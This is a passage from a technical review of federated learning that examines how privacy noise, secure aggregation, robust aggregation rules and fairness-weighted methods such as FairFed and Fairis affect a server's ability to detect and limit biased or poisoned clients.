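Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a result can depend on one person's or one client's data. Systems meet this limit by adding random noise, and a tighter limit requires more noise.

A privacy guarantee for individuals does not necessarily hide information about groups. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, removing one changes the share of women by at most 0.1 percentage points, so noise that hides whether any one patient is in the data may leave that share easy to estimate. If the guarantee instead covers a client's whole contribution, the noise must also obscure the client's group make-up.

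What the server can see also depends on who adds the noise. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had trained more than thirty Gboard language models with the server adding noise after aggregation. This protects people's data from anyone who later receives the model, but the server can see the exact sum before it adds the noise. If clients add the noise before they send their updates, the server sees only noisy updates.

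Even noisy updates can leak information. Ma and colleagues report that their attack still works under differential privacy because they add similar noise when they train the simulated clients. They found that earlier attacks, which relied on exact changes to the output layer, did not work well with noise. *IntraShuffler* (2026) studies clients that choose how much noise to add to their updates, then send them through a service that removes the clients' identities. An attacker could still infer rough properties of a client's data and link updates from the same client across rounds. Updates were easier to link when clients chose to add less noise.

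Noise is a bigger problem for small consortia. If each client adds the same amount, the average over 13 banks is about 22 times as noisy as the average over 6,500 phones. Kerkouche and colleagues say many companies are reluctant to use differential privacy for this reason. *FPLIER* (2026), a biomedical project, uses secure aggregation without differential privacy and tests which settings appear safe in practice.

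### Which systems hide updates today?

Daly and colleagues report that in 2024 Google used secure aggregation for Gboard language models and for a model that helps select text on Android. They also describe two alternatives. One splits the work between several aggregators that do not share what they receive. The other combines the updates inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the operator cannot look into. Meta has described a system that uses this second approach.

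Google has since moved Gboard training to trusted execution environments too, which changes what "federated" means. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones no longer compute updates. They encrypt their training data and upload it, and Google trains the model on its own servers without being able to read the data. Each upload comes with a list of permitted programs, and the protected hardware receives the decryption key only to run one of them. Google publishes the programs in a public log so that outsiders can check them.

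The new system also reduces the participation bias described earlier. When Google trained a Japanese keyboard model the old way, 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed over 38 days. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to contribute. With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally. Most of the available phones that did not upload in time had no suitable data.

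This design could in principle help with a bias audit. A permitted program could compare error rates between groups and release only the totals, without showing anyone individual records. But the uploads would have to include the sensitive attribute, and Google would have to list the program before phones sent their data. The design also depends on secure hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions have known weaknesses.

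Use of secure aggregation varies outside the big phone systems. Kerkouche and colleagues call it indispensable to any federated learning protocol, but *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026), which studies sensors in vehicles, describes the coordination it requires as unsuitable for many small devices.

### What the server can detect

The table shows what an ordinary federated server can detect in each situation. "Groups known" means that clients have the sensitive attributes of the people in their records and that any test data on the server also include these attributes.

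| Single updates visible | Groups known | Server has test data | What the server can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | How the global model changes, but not how it treats groups |
| No | No | Yes | The global model's overall accuracy |
| No | Yes | No | Only what clients report, such as their own fairness gaps or securely summed group counts |
| No | Yes | Yes | The global model's fairness gap on the test data, but not which client caused it |
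| Yes | No | No | Unusual updates, and possibly the mix of labels behind them |
| Yes | No | Yes | The accuracy of each client's model |
| Yes | Yes | No | Unusual updates, which the server can compare with the gaps that clients report |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The fairness gap of each client's model on the test data |

Secure aggregation doesn't affect the server's ability to measure the global model's fairness gap, because the measurement requires only the finished model and suitable test data. Missing group information is a bigger obstacle to measuring the gap. Secure aggregation does make it harder to identify which client is responsible, although changes in which clients take part may still provide some clues.

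Even when the server has everything in the last row, it evaluates each client's model on the server's own test records. If a client's customers differ from the people in those records, the client's model may look fairer or less fair than it is for the people it affects.

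## Could the server tell a biased client from an unusual honest one?

A server that can see every client's update but has no test data can still compare the updates with each other. Robust aggregation rules do this, replacing FedAvg's average with a result that a few strange updates cannot move far. Their designers were mostly worried about sabotage and broken machines. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that a single faulty machine can skew a plain average by any amount. Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send anything at all, and honest if it follows the training procedure.

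An honest client in this sense can still be biased. For example, a bank might train faithfully on decades of loan decisions that refused women. Ideally, the server would limit the influence of such a client without also losing the contribution of a clinic whose updates look unusual because it treats patients the other hospitals rarely see.

### Four robust rules

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the clients' updates and $f$ the number of bad clients that the server wants to be able to tolerate.

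- Krum gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it. The server then uses only the update with the lowest score.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean deletes the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the other $n-2f$.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, $\arg\min_v \sum_i \|v-x_i\|$.

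All four assume that bad updates lie far from good ones. This is reasonable if the clients have similar data, because honest updates then differ only by chance. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* analyses the case where every machine's records are drawn from one distribution, which is rarely true of federated clients.

The median would work well for the three banks whose models put weights of 0, 0 and 0.9 on an applicant's sex, because it would give 0, while averaging gives 0.3. But it would also discard the third bank's value if that bank were right and the other two were wrong.

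### Seven clients against three

Suppose ten hospitals train a diagnostic model together. One parameter matters only for patients with a rare inherited condition, and only three of the hospitals treat such patients. Those three send an update of 1 for this parameter, and the other seven send 0 because none of their records affect it. All ten hospitals are honest, and the true mean is 0.3.

If the server is set to tolerate three bad clients, all four rules give 0. Under Krum, each 0 has at least five identical neighbours and scores 0, while each 1 has only two identical neighbours and scores 3. The trimmed mean deletes all three 1s. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is also 0.

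Any other rule with the usual guarantee would do the same. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call an aggregation rule $F$ robust to $f$ bad clients if there is a constant $\kappa$ such that, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ updates,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. The set $S$ stands for the honest clients, and the inequality has to hold for every possible $S$ because the server does not know who they are. Now let $S$ be the seven hospitals that sent 0. Their average is 0 and they do not differ from each other, so the right-hand side is 0. The rule must therefore output 0.

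Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) write in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that if $n-f$ updates agree, "any reasonable aggregation rule should output the common value", and that the case is of little interest. That may be true for the study of sabotage, but the case matters a great deal to the patients at the other three hospitals.

The harm from using the median also grows over time. Suppose that in every round the three hospitals train the parameter to 1 and the other seven leave it unchanged. With averaging, the global value rises from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66, and approaches 1, which is the right value for the only patients it affects. With the median, it stays at 0 no matter how long training lasts.

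Robust aggregation can also strengthen a bias that most clients share. If seven of ten banks send models with a weight of 0.9 on sex and the other three send models with a weight of 0, averaging gives 0.63, but a rule that tolerates three bad clients must give 0.9.

### Bad updates that look normal

MultiKrum averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of using just one. Many practitioners prefer it to Krum, and Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that it is robust. Their paper also gives an example with ten clients in which it goes badly wrong. Three honest clients send −1, four honest clients send 0, and three attackers send 0.99. The honest clients' average is −0.43.

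If MultiKrum keeps seven updates, it drops the three honest clients at −1 and keeps the attackers, because the honest three lie slightly further out. The seven it keeps average 0.42, while the plain mean of all the updates is almost exactly 0, much closer to the honest average. MultiKrum still counts as robust here, because its squared error is only about three times the variance among the honest clients.

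An attacker can also hide within the variation among honest updates. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) test one such attack in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates, then sends an update about a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean in their setup. If honest values of a parameter follow a normal distribution, about 80% of them lie further from the mean than that. Each push is small, but the attacker can push in the same direction every round.

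Bias against a group may be especially easy to hide because it can involve few parameters. In Chang and Shokri's income model, only 104 of the 1,792 parameters applied directly to sex. Suppose honest updates differ by about the same amount in every parameter, and a client shifts only those 104 by that amount. Its update's squared distance from the others would grow by about 6%, and its distance by about 3%. This would barely affect how Krum and the geometric median treat the update, because both use the distance across all parameters. The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and should do better, which fits Kasyap and colleagues' finding that it limited fairness poisoning in most of their tests.

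### A test with no attackers

Karimireddy and colleagues also measured how much robust rules reduce accuracy when every client is honest. They had 24 clients train a model to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set. For the harder version, they made each digit about half as common as the one before, so the most common outnumbered the rarest by 500 to 1. They then sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the clients, so most clients had only one digit. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

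| Aggregation rule | Similar data at every client | Sorted and unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |

The two versions appear to differ both in how the researchers divided the images and in how rare some digits were. But the plain mean did equally well on both versions, so the harder one was not harder for every rule.

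The median's 80% accuracy makes it look better than it was. The three most common digits made up about 87.5% of the images, and the test set had the same imbalance, so a model could fail on every image of the other seven digits and still score about 87.5%. Karimireddy and colleagues say that Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, a model that knew only three would score about 30%. Since the seven rarest digits made up only about 12.5% of the images, about three of the 24 clients held all of them, and those clients were in much the same position as the three hospitals.

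Robust rules may also neglect rare cases even when clients have similar data. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that fairness collapsed when privacy noise was combined with the coordinate-wise median, even though the clients' records came from the same distribution. According to the paper, heterogeneous data would probably make this worse. But the experiments used only one dataset of network traffic, and the paper calls for better measures to separate the effect of the method from the effect of having few examples of some attacks.

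### Why centred clipping did better

Centred clipping starts from a guess $v$ at the average and shortens any update that lies further from it than a radius $\tau$:

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right)$$

Centred clipping matched the plain mean in the MNIST test, perhaps because the radius was wide enough to leave most updates alone. For the ten hospitals, a guess of 0 and a radius of 1 or more would give the true mean of 0.3. This is consistent with the proof, because centred clipping with a fixed radius does not satisfy Allouah and colleagues' definition. It could satisfy the definition only if the radius depended on how much the honest clients differ, which the server does not know. Karimireddy and colleagues used a fixed radius and left adjusting it automatically for later work.

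Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, found that a shortened update still pulls on the result, so a large group of attackers can pull it steadily in one direction. In their example, ten honest clients send points scattered around (0, 0) and nine attackers send points near (10, 10). The result drifts away from the honest average even if it starts there. Their own rule ignores any update beyond the threshold. This removes the attackers' pull, but it would also exclude the three hospitals if their updates lay beyond it.

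### Two worlds with the same updates

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule can solve this problem in general. Let $\delta$ be the share of bad clients. Let $\zeta^2$ limit the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient, so that a larger $\zeta$ allows more heterogeneous data. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the final model has

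$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(w)\|^2 \ge \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}$$

where $F$ is the honest clients' average loss. The gradient would be zero at the model that is best for them, so this is a limit on how close the server can get to it.

The proof compares two scenarios, which a variation of the hospital example can illustrate. In both, seven honest hospitals have records that point to a value of 0. In the first, the other three are also honest and have equally strong evidence for 1, so the best value for all ten is 0.3. In the second, the other three are attackers who behave exactly as if they had such evidence, so the best value for the seven honest hospitals is 0.

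The server receives the same updates whether the three clients are honest or attackers, so it ends up with the same model. A final value of 0 is wrong by 0.3 if they are honest, and a final value of 0.3 is wrong by 0.3 if they are attackers. The best compromise is 0.15, which is wrong by 0.15 either way. More rounds do not help, because the updates in the two cases stay identical in every round.

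The theorem assumes that attackers can send anything and that the server has no other information about who is honest. It holds even for simple losses that are smooth and have a single minimum. The limit describes the worst case, and some attackers are easy to catch, such as one who sends a million when everyone else sends about 1. If all the honest clients have identical data, then $\zeta=0$ and the limit disappears, since the majority will agree exactly.

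The same argument applies to biased records even when there is no attacker. Suppose women at one bank really did default more often, and another bank wrongly recorded the same number of defaults for its female customers. If the two banks' records are otherwise the same, so are their updates. No calculation on those updates can show which bank's records are wrong.

### When more flexible models help

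Karimireddy and colleagues offer one way around the limit. If the model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once, the honest clients' gradients all shrink towards zero as training goes on, so an attacker who keeps trying to move the model stands out more and more. They consider this flexibility typical of realistic deep learning.

The theorem behind this requires honest clients to agree closely even before the end of training. For the geometric median combined with bucketing (described below), if a tenth of clients are bad, the constants in the proof require a typical honest gradient to differ from the average by no more than about 10% of the average's size. Such constants are often much stricter than necessary, so the method might work under weaker conditions.

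A more flexible model does not help if the clients' records contradict each other. If one bank approved applicants whom another would have refused on the same information, a model whose inputs don't identify the bank cannot fit both banks' decisions.

More recent theory has not removed this basic limit. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) divide the total error into a part that shrinks with more training and a part that never goes away. They prove lower bounds for both and, for the kind of loss that neural networks have, give a method that essentially reaches them. For a given quality of aggregation rule, the permanent part is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}\,\zeta$, so it doubles if honest clients differ twice as much ($\zeta$) or if the share of bad clients ($\delta$) rises fourfold.

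### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose mixing the updates before applying a robust rule. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. Each average represents a broader mix of clients than a single update does.

Ten hospitals in buckets of two give five bucket averages. With probability two-thirds, the three hospitals that sent 1 land in different buckets, the averages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the median is 0.5. Otherwise, two of the three share a bucket and the median is 0. Over many rounds the median averages 0.33, close to the true mean of 0.3, although no single round gives 0.3.

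Bucketing also weakens protection against attackers. If the three clients are attackers who send 100, the median of the buckets is 50 in two-thirds of rounds, whereas the median of the ten original updates would be 0. One bad client spoils its whole bucket, so buckets of two can double the bad share. Wang and colleagues point out that a rule that could withstand up to half of clients being bad can then withstand only a quarter in the worst case.

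In the MNIST test without attackers, buckets of two raised accuracy from 89.90% to 93.27% for Krum, from 80.36% to 95.59% for the median, and from 82.60% to 97.34% for the geometric median. All three were still less accurate than the plain mean.

The researchers also tried an attack in which 5 of 25 clients copied one honest client's update. Every update was one an honest client had computed, so none looked false, but the copied client's data counted six times. With digits sorted by client, the plain mean reached 92.73% accuracy, while the geometric median reached 78.93%, the median 64.27% and Krum 37.33%. Bucketing helped all three robust rules, but only the geometric median, at 91.17%, came close to the mean. Attackers could amplify a biased bank's influence in the same way, without adding any bias of their own.

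Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky shuffle in bucketing can spread the attackers across many buckets. Their alternative, nearest neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself, before applying a robust rule. This keeps the full guarantee and achieves the best possible order of error. But for the ten hospitals, each 0 stays at 0 and each 1 becomes 3/7, so the median is still 0. Any method that keeps the guarantee for three bad clients must produce the same result.

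### Guessing how many clients are bad

The server has to choose $f$ without knowing how many bad clients there are. The table shows what the trimmed mean gives for ten clients when seven send 0. In one case, the other three are honest and send 1, so the right answer is 0.3. In the other, they are attackers who send 100, and the right answer is 0.

| Values deleted at each end | Three honest clients send 1 | Three attackers send 100 |
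|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that both kinds of mistake matter in general. If the server underestimates the number of bad clients, the error can be arbitrarily large. If it prepares for $\hat f$ bad clients and there are really $f$, with $f\le\hat f$, the worst-case squared error is at least

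$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

times the variance among the honest updates. With no bad clients and $\hat f=3$, this is 3/7. The hospital example reaches it exactly, since the squared error is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21. The limit is 1/9 if the server prepares for one bad client and 2/3 if it prepares for four.

A cautious operator might assume the largest number of attackers the method can handle. Wang and colleagues find that their rule remains robust if the server always assumes that about half the clients are bad. That may be sensible against sabotage, but the server could then erase the influence of an honest minority that makes up nearly half the clients.

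### When the plain mean does better

Robust aggregation rules are designed for attackers who can send any update, but biased clients often just train as instructed on biased data. A bank that does this with its records may have only limited influence on the model, and averaging already dilutes that influence.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation for label poisoning, where some clients have false labels but otherwise follow the procedure. Suppose a poisoned client's gradient differs from the average honest gradient by at most $A$, and an honest client's by at most $\xi$. If a share $\delta$ of clients are poisoned, the lasting error is of order $\delta^2A^2$ with the plain mean and $\rho^2\xi^2$ with a robust rule. The value of $\rho$ depends on the rule, and it cannot be smaller than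 $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when fewer than a third of clients are poisoned.

The plain mean therefore tends to do better when honest clients differ from each other about as much as poisoned clients differ from them. Robust rules tend to do better when honest clients are similar, because $\xi$ is then small. The trimmed mean's error bound grows with $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$. If $A$ and $\xi$ are equal, and ignoring constants, it is about 1.6 times the plain mean's bound with 10% of clients poisoned, and 25 times with 40%.

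Experiments with one poisoned client in ten are consistent with this. When each client had images from only one class, the plain mean was the most accurate rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When clients had similar data, the robust rules clearly beat the mean for a simple model on MNIST, but most rules did about equally well for neural networks. With moderately different data, the best rule depended on the task.

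Peng and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results do not show which rule gives the narrowest fairness gap. They also assumed that poisoned clients follow the procedure. If a client can send any update, the limit $A$ no longer applies and plain averaging offers no protection.

### FairMean

Plain averaging includes unusual clients' updates, though the resulting model may still perform poorly on their data. One remedy is to give more weight to clients with a high loss, but this can also give more weight to clients with false labels, because false labels cause a high loss too.

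Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, limit how much extra weight a client can get. Each client multiplies its gradient by

$$1+\beta\,\frac{\ell}{\ell+m}$$

where $\ell$ is its loss and $\beta$ and $m$ are fixed positive numbers. The server then takes a plain average. A client with zero loss has a weight of 1, one with a loss of $m$ has $1+\beta/2$, and no client can exceed $1+\beta$.

The test used ten clients, two of them poisoned. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for the honest client on which the model performed worst. It includes q-FFL, an earlier method that also favours high-loss clients but sets no upper limit.

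| Method | No false labels | Random false labels | Labels swapped in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 54.6% | 37.6% | 33.0% |
| q-FFL | 57.2% | 46.3% | 38.4% |
| q-FFL with trimmed mean | 57.2% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| FairMean | 55.9% | 52.0% | 51.0% |

FairMean had the best result of the seven methods under both attacks, but the next-best methods, which are not in the table, were only 1.2 and 0.4 percentage points behind. FairMean's average accuracy across clients was similar to FedAvg's.

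When the attack used random false labels, trimming made the model get almost everything wrong for the worst-served client. The two q-FFL versions have identical results without an attack, so the researchers probably turned trimming off when they knew that no client was poisoned. A real server would not know whether any client was poisoned, so its trimming might do the same damage with no attacker present.

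FairMean aims for similar accuracy at every client, but it could worsen bias against a group. In the three-bank example, the biased bank may well have the highest loss, because the global model disagrees with its past decisions. With $\beta=1$, its weight in the average could approach twice that of the other banks, which would raise the global model's weight on sex from 0.3 to as much as 0.45. The cap limits the damage, but Zheng and colleagues leave for future work how to account for harmless differences in data when dealing with false labels.

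### Mislabelled data or rare data?

*FedPCA* (2025) tries to separate these cases by having each client also report its average loss and a "dispersion score" calculated from its data. The server uses the two numbers to sort clients into three groups. Low loss with high dispersion suggests common data, while high loss with low dispersion suggests rare data. If the loss is unexpectedly high for the dispersion score, the server treats the client's data as mislabelled.

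This might catch random labelling errors, but consistent discrimination is harder to detect. If a bank refused nearly all women, its labels would follow a simple pattern that a model can learn, so its loss might not be unusually high. The bank also calculates both numbers itself, so a dishonest one could report figures typical of a client with rare data.

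## Can the server rely on fairness scores that clients report?

A server that only compares updates cannot measure a fairness gap, but clients that know people's sex or race can measure it and report the result. FairFed, from 2021, compares each client's gap with the gap across all clients and gives less weight to clients whose gap is far from the overall gap. Fairis, from August 2026, gives less weight to clients with a wide gap. Both methods depend on clients reporting their gaps truthfully.

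### FairFed

Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, start from FedAvg's weights, which are the clients' shares of the records. In each round, client $k$ tests the current global model on its own records and finds the gap $F_k$. The gap has a sign here, negative if the model favours the privileged group and positive if it favours the other. Let $F$ be the same model's gap across all clients' records together, and let $\Delta_k = |F - F_k|$ be client $k$'s distance from it. The weight then changes to

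$$\bar\omega_k \leftarrow \bar\omega_k - \beta\left(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta\right)$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average distance and $\beta$ sets how fast weights can change. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one. If a client has no qualified people from one of the groups, its gap is undefined, and the method uses the distance between its accuracy and the overall accuracy instead.

Suppose the global model has gaps of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 at three banks of equal size, and an overall gap of 0.20. The banks' distances from the overall gap are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. With $\beta=1$, the weights of the first two banks rise from 0.333 to 0.367, and the third's falls to 0.267. If the gaps stayed the same, the third bank would have no weight left after five rounds.

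If the gaps are instead 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10, with an overall gap of 0.30, the distances are the same as before. FairFed therefore takes weight away from the bank where the model is fairest, because it favours clients whose gaps are close to the overall gap, even when those gaps are large. For this reason, Ezzeldin and colleagues expect clients to reduce bias in their own training as well. In one of their tests, at least 40% of clients had to do this before FairFed beat ordinary averaging with local reweighting.

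FairFed works with secure aggregation. Clients mask their contributions to the overall gap, so the server learns $F$ but no single $F_k$. Each client then calculates its own weight and sends its model multiplied by that weight. This keeps the clients' gaps private, but it also prevents the server from checking any client's calculation.

The table shows the original results for the equal opportunity gap. Adult and COMPAS are the income and reoffending datasets from earlier sections. The last two rows use census records from 51 states and territories, and daily stress reports from three groups of nurses.

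| Data | FedAvg | FedAvg with local reweighting | FairFed with local reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, very different clients | −0.174 | −0.065 | −0.017 |
| Adult, similar clients | −0.180 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| COMPAS, very different clients | −0.065 | −0.062 | −0.057 |
| COMPAS, similar clients | −0.078 | −0.077 | −0.061 |
| Census income, by race | −0.062 | −0.066 | −0.050 |
| Nurses' stress, by sex | −0.199 | −0.064 | 0.004 |

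FairFed improved on local reweighting in every row, but often by very little. The results for Adult and COMPAS may also look better than they should, because Ezzeldin and colleagues averaged signed gaps over 20 runs. Gaps of −0.2 and 0.2 in two runs would average to zero. For every method, they also chose the settings whose average came closest to zero. The result for the nurses comes from a weak model, with an accuracy of 55.6%, compared with about 53% for always answering "not stressed".

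FairFed was designed to address accidental bias, and it did no better than FedAvg in the attack tests by Kasyap and colleagues. This is unsurprising because each client scores the global model on its own records, so the score does not measure the update the client sends. If all clients have similar records, their scores will be similar too, even if one of them sends biased updates.

### Fairis

Trivedi and colleagues score each client's own model instead. After local training, client $k$ measures that model's equal opportunity gap on its own records and reports it as a number $F_k$ between 0 and 1, without a sign. The server chooses a constant $h$ greater than 1 and sets the weights to

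$$\omega_k = \frac{h-F_k}{\sum_j (h-F_j)}$$

With $h=1.01$ and reported gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, the differences $h-F_k$ are 0.16, 0.79 and 0.79. Dividing each by their sum, 1.74, gives client weights of 0.09, 0.45 and 0.45. If the first client were the biased bank that trains the model's weight on sex to 0.9 while the other two train it to 0, the average would be about 0.08 instead of the 0.30 that equal client weights would give.

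A larger $h$ makes the weights more equal. With $h=1.32$, they would be 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41. The formula doesn't include the number of records each client has, but Trivedi and colleagues also test a version, Fairis-N, that multiplies each difference by that number.

They prove that a client's weight always falls when its reported gap rises and the other reports stay the same, so a biased client can never get the weight it would have if it were perfectly fair. Likewise, the total weight of a group of colluding clients falls when any member's gap rises. They also prove that no client's weight reaches zero, because $h$ is larger than any possible gap. The researchers have checked these proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

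The guarantee of a positive weight matters because removing a biased client also removes its customers' data. If most of a region's minority borrowers use one biased bank, a model trained without that bank may serve them worse. But the weight can still be very small, and Trivedi and colleagues accept that a client with a weight of 0.005 contributes little to any one round.

### Why the server also has to limit the size of updates

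A client's effect on the global model is its weight multiplied by its update. In the example, the biased client's weight fell from 0.333 to 0.092. The client can cancel this reduction by making its update 3.6 times as large.

Fairis therefore includes clipping, in which the server shortens any update longer than a limit $C$. This limits how far a client can move the global model in a round, which would otherwise have no maximum. For a client with weight $\omega_k$, the maximum is $\omega_k C$, which falls as the client's reported gap rises.

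Trivedi and colleagues set $C$ at the 90th percentile of update lengths in a trial run without attackers. Clipping then shortened between 9% and 31% of honest updates, depending on the experiment. A real operator may be unable to run a trial that it knows is free of attackers. It would also need to see or otherwise check the length of each update, which basic secure aggregation hides.

The limit restricts how far the model moves, not how much its fairness gap changes. An attacker that puts its whole permitted update into the few parameters that control the effect of sex could do far more harm than an honest client whose update has the same length.

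### How well it contained an attacker

The attack tests used three clients, one of them malicious. The clients shared only the first two of their models' four layers and kept the rest private, so the setup differed slightly from ordinary federated learning. The table shows the malicious client's weight under Fairis with $h=1.01$, averaged over three runs. The number in brackets is how much the attack changed that client's accuracy. Equal weighting would give the client a weight of 0.333.

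| Attack strength | German credit | Taiwan credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.324 (0.040) | 0.268 (0.012) | 0.343 (0.057) |
| 0.5 | 0.224 (0.063) | 0.198 (0.005) | 0.335 (0.183) |
| 1 | 0.118 (0.070) | 0.152 (0.038) | 0.336 (0.238) |
| 2 | 0.005 (0.145) | 0.048 (0.111) | 0.183 (0.201) |

The best evidence for Fairis is the Taiwan result at strength 0.5. The attacker's weight fell 41%, from 0.333 to 0.198, even though its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, which nobody would notice.

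Trivedi and colleagues used equal weights as the baseline for that comparison because Fairis ignores client size, so comparing it with FedAvg would mix the effect of the fairness scores with the effect of ignoring size. But an operator is more likely to use FedAvg, which would have given this attacker a weight of only 0.210 because it held relatively few records. Compared with FedAvg, Fairis cut the attacker's weight by about 6% at strength 0.5 and raised it at strength 0.25. Fairis-N would be a better test for such an operator, but the paper reports its weights only for the strongest attack, where it gave the Taiwan attacker a weight of 0.007.

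On Adult, the attacker got slightly more than an equal share at the three lower strengths. Another way to write the formula explains why:

$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\bar F - F_k}{Kh - \sum_j F_j}$$

where $K$ is the number of clients and $\bar F$ is the average reported gap. A client gets more than $1/K$ whenever its gap is below average. The honest clients' own models were so unfair on Adult that the attacker's looked slightly better. An attacker with a gap of 0.50 among two honest clients with gaps of 0.70 would get a weight of 0.45.

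Reducing the attacker's weight did not reliably help the other clients. At the highest strength, the honest clients' average gap on Taiwan credit was 0.485 with FedAvg and 0.409 with Fairis. On Adult, it was 0.519 with FedAvg and 0.510 with Fairis. On German credit, Fairis cut the attacker's weight from FedAvg's 0.395 to 0.005, but the honest clients' gap rose slightly from 0.378 to 0.386. The paper's text reports an improvement on German credit, from 0.390 to 0.364, which contradicts its table. The private layers may explain part of why reducing the attacker's weight did not reliably help, since they would protect honest clients from some of the attacker's influence under any rule.

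### Ordinary data without an attacker

Trivedi and colleagues also compared the rules when all clients were honest but their data differed in labels and group membership. The table shows equal opportunity gaps for five clients that shared the whole model. FairFed used $\beta=1$, and both versions of Fairis used $h=1.01$.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Equal weights | FairFed | Fairis | Fairis-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
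| German credit | 0.098 | 0.252 | 0.098 | 0.252 | 0.098 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.161 | 0.304 | 0.190 | 0.231 | 0.087 |
| Adult | 0.209 | 0.194 | 0.150 | 0.184 | 0.221 |

No rule was best on all three datasets. The standard deviations were large, between 0.06 and 0.25, so most of the differences between rules could be due to chance.

The German results fall into two sets, with identical results within each, because every client reported a gap of about zero. That dataset has only 1,000 people, and each client's network had memorized its few training records, so it approved every qualified person in them, whichever group they belonged to. Fairis then gave all clients equal weights, while FairFed and Fairis-N gave the same weights as FedAvg. On people outside the training data, the gaps ranged from 0.098 to 0.252. The clients had reported truthfully, but their gaps on training records did not show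 how the models would treat new people. Scoring each model on records kept out of training would avoid this, although a small client may not have many to spare.

A single prediction can also change a client's share a lot, and this is most likely at clients with few people from a minority. For example, a clinic might have only one woman who should get a treatment, and a model that recommends the treatment for 80% of the men who should. Its gap is 0.2 if the model also recommends it for her and 0.8 if it doesn't. With $h=1.01$, the clinic's share before normalising is 0.81 in the first case and 0.21 in the second, almost a fourfold difference.

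A client's fairness gap can also differ between its own records and a common test set. At the highest attack strength on Adult, Fairis cut the attacker's weight to 0.183, which implies that the attacker had reported a wider gap than the honest clients. On a common set of test records, however, the attacker's gap was 0.387, narrower than the honest clients' average of 0.510.

### Absolute and relative scores

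Fairis weights each client by its fairness gap, while FairFed weights it by how far that gap is from the overall gap. An attacker can exploit FairFed by trying to match the overall gap. If it succeeds, its distance is zero and its weight rises even though its model is biased. In a worked example by Trivedi and colleagues, with two honest clients whose gaps are 0.10 and 0.85, the attacker has all the weight after four rounds.

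The attack was much weaker in the experiments. The overall gap includes the attacker's own score, so an attacker that keeps matching it ends up at the honest clients' average and can stay only as biased as they are. On German credit, the honest clients reported gaps near zero, and the attacker gained almost nothing. Its weight rose from 0.342 to 0.349, but its gap on the test data was only 0.145, compared with 0.696 when it attacked at full strength. On the other two datasets, it did not match the overall gap within 16 rounds.

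These experiments used a version of FairFed in which clients score their own models. In the original FairFed, clients score the global model, so an attacker cannot control its score just by training its own model differently. But the attacker may not need to control its score, because if its records are typical, its distance is already close to zero, and it can send a biased update without raising that distance.

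Fairis is safe from this kind of matching because it ignores the overall gap, but that is also why it failed on Adult. Trivedi and colleagues leave open how to design a rule that attackers cannot exploit and that works when most clients are unfair.

Fairis also ignores the direction of the bias. If two banks' models favour men by 0.2 and a third bank's favours women by 0.4, a plain average of the three models could be balanced. But Fairis gives the third bank a weight of only 0.27. If the gaps averaged the same way as parameters, the combined model would favour men by about 0.04.

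### False scores

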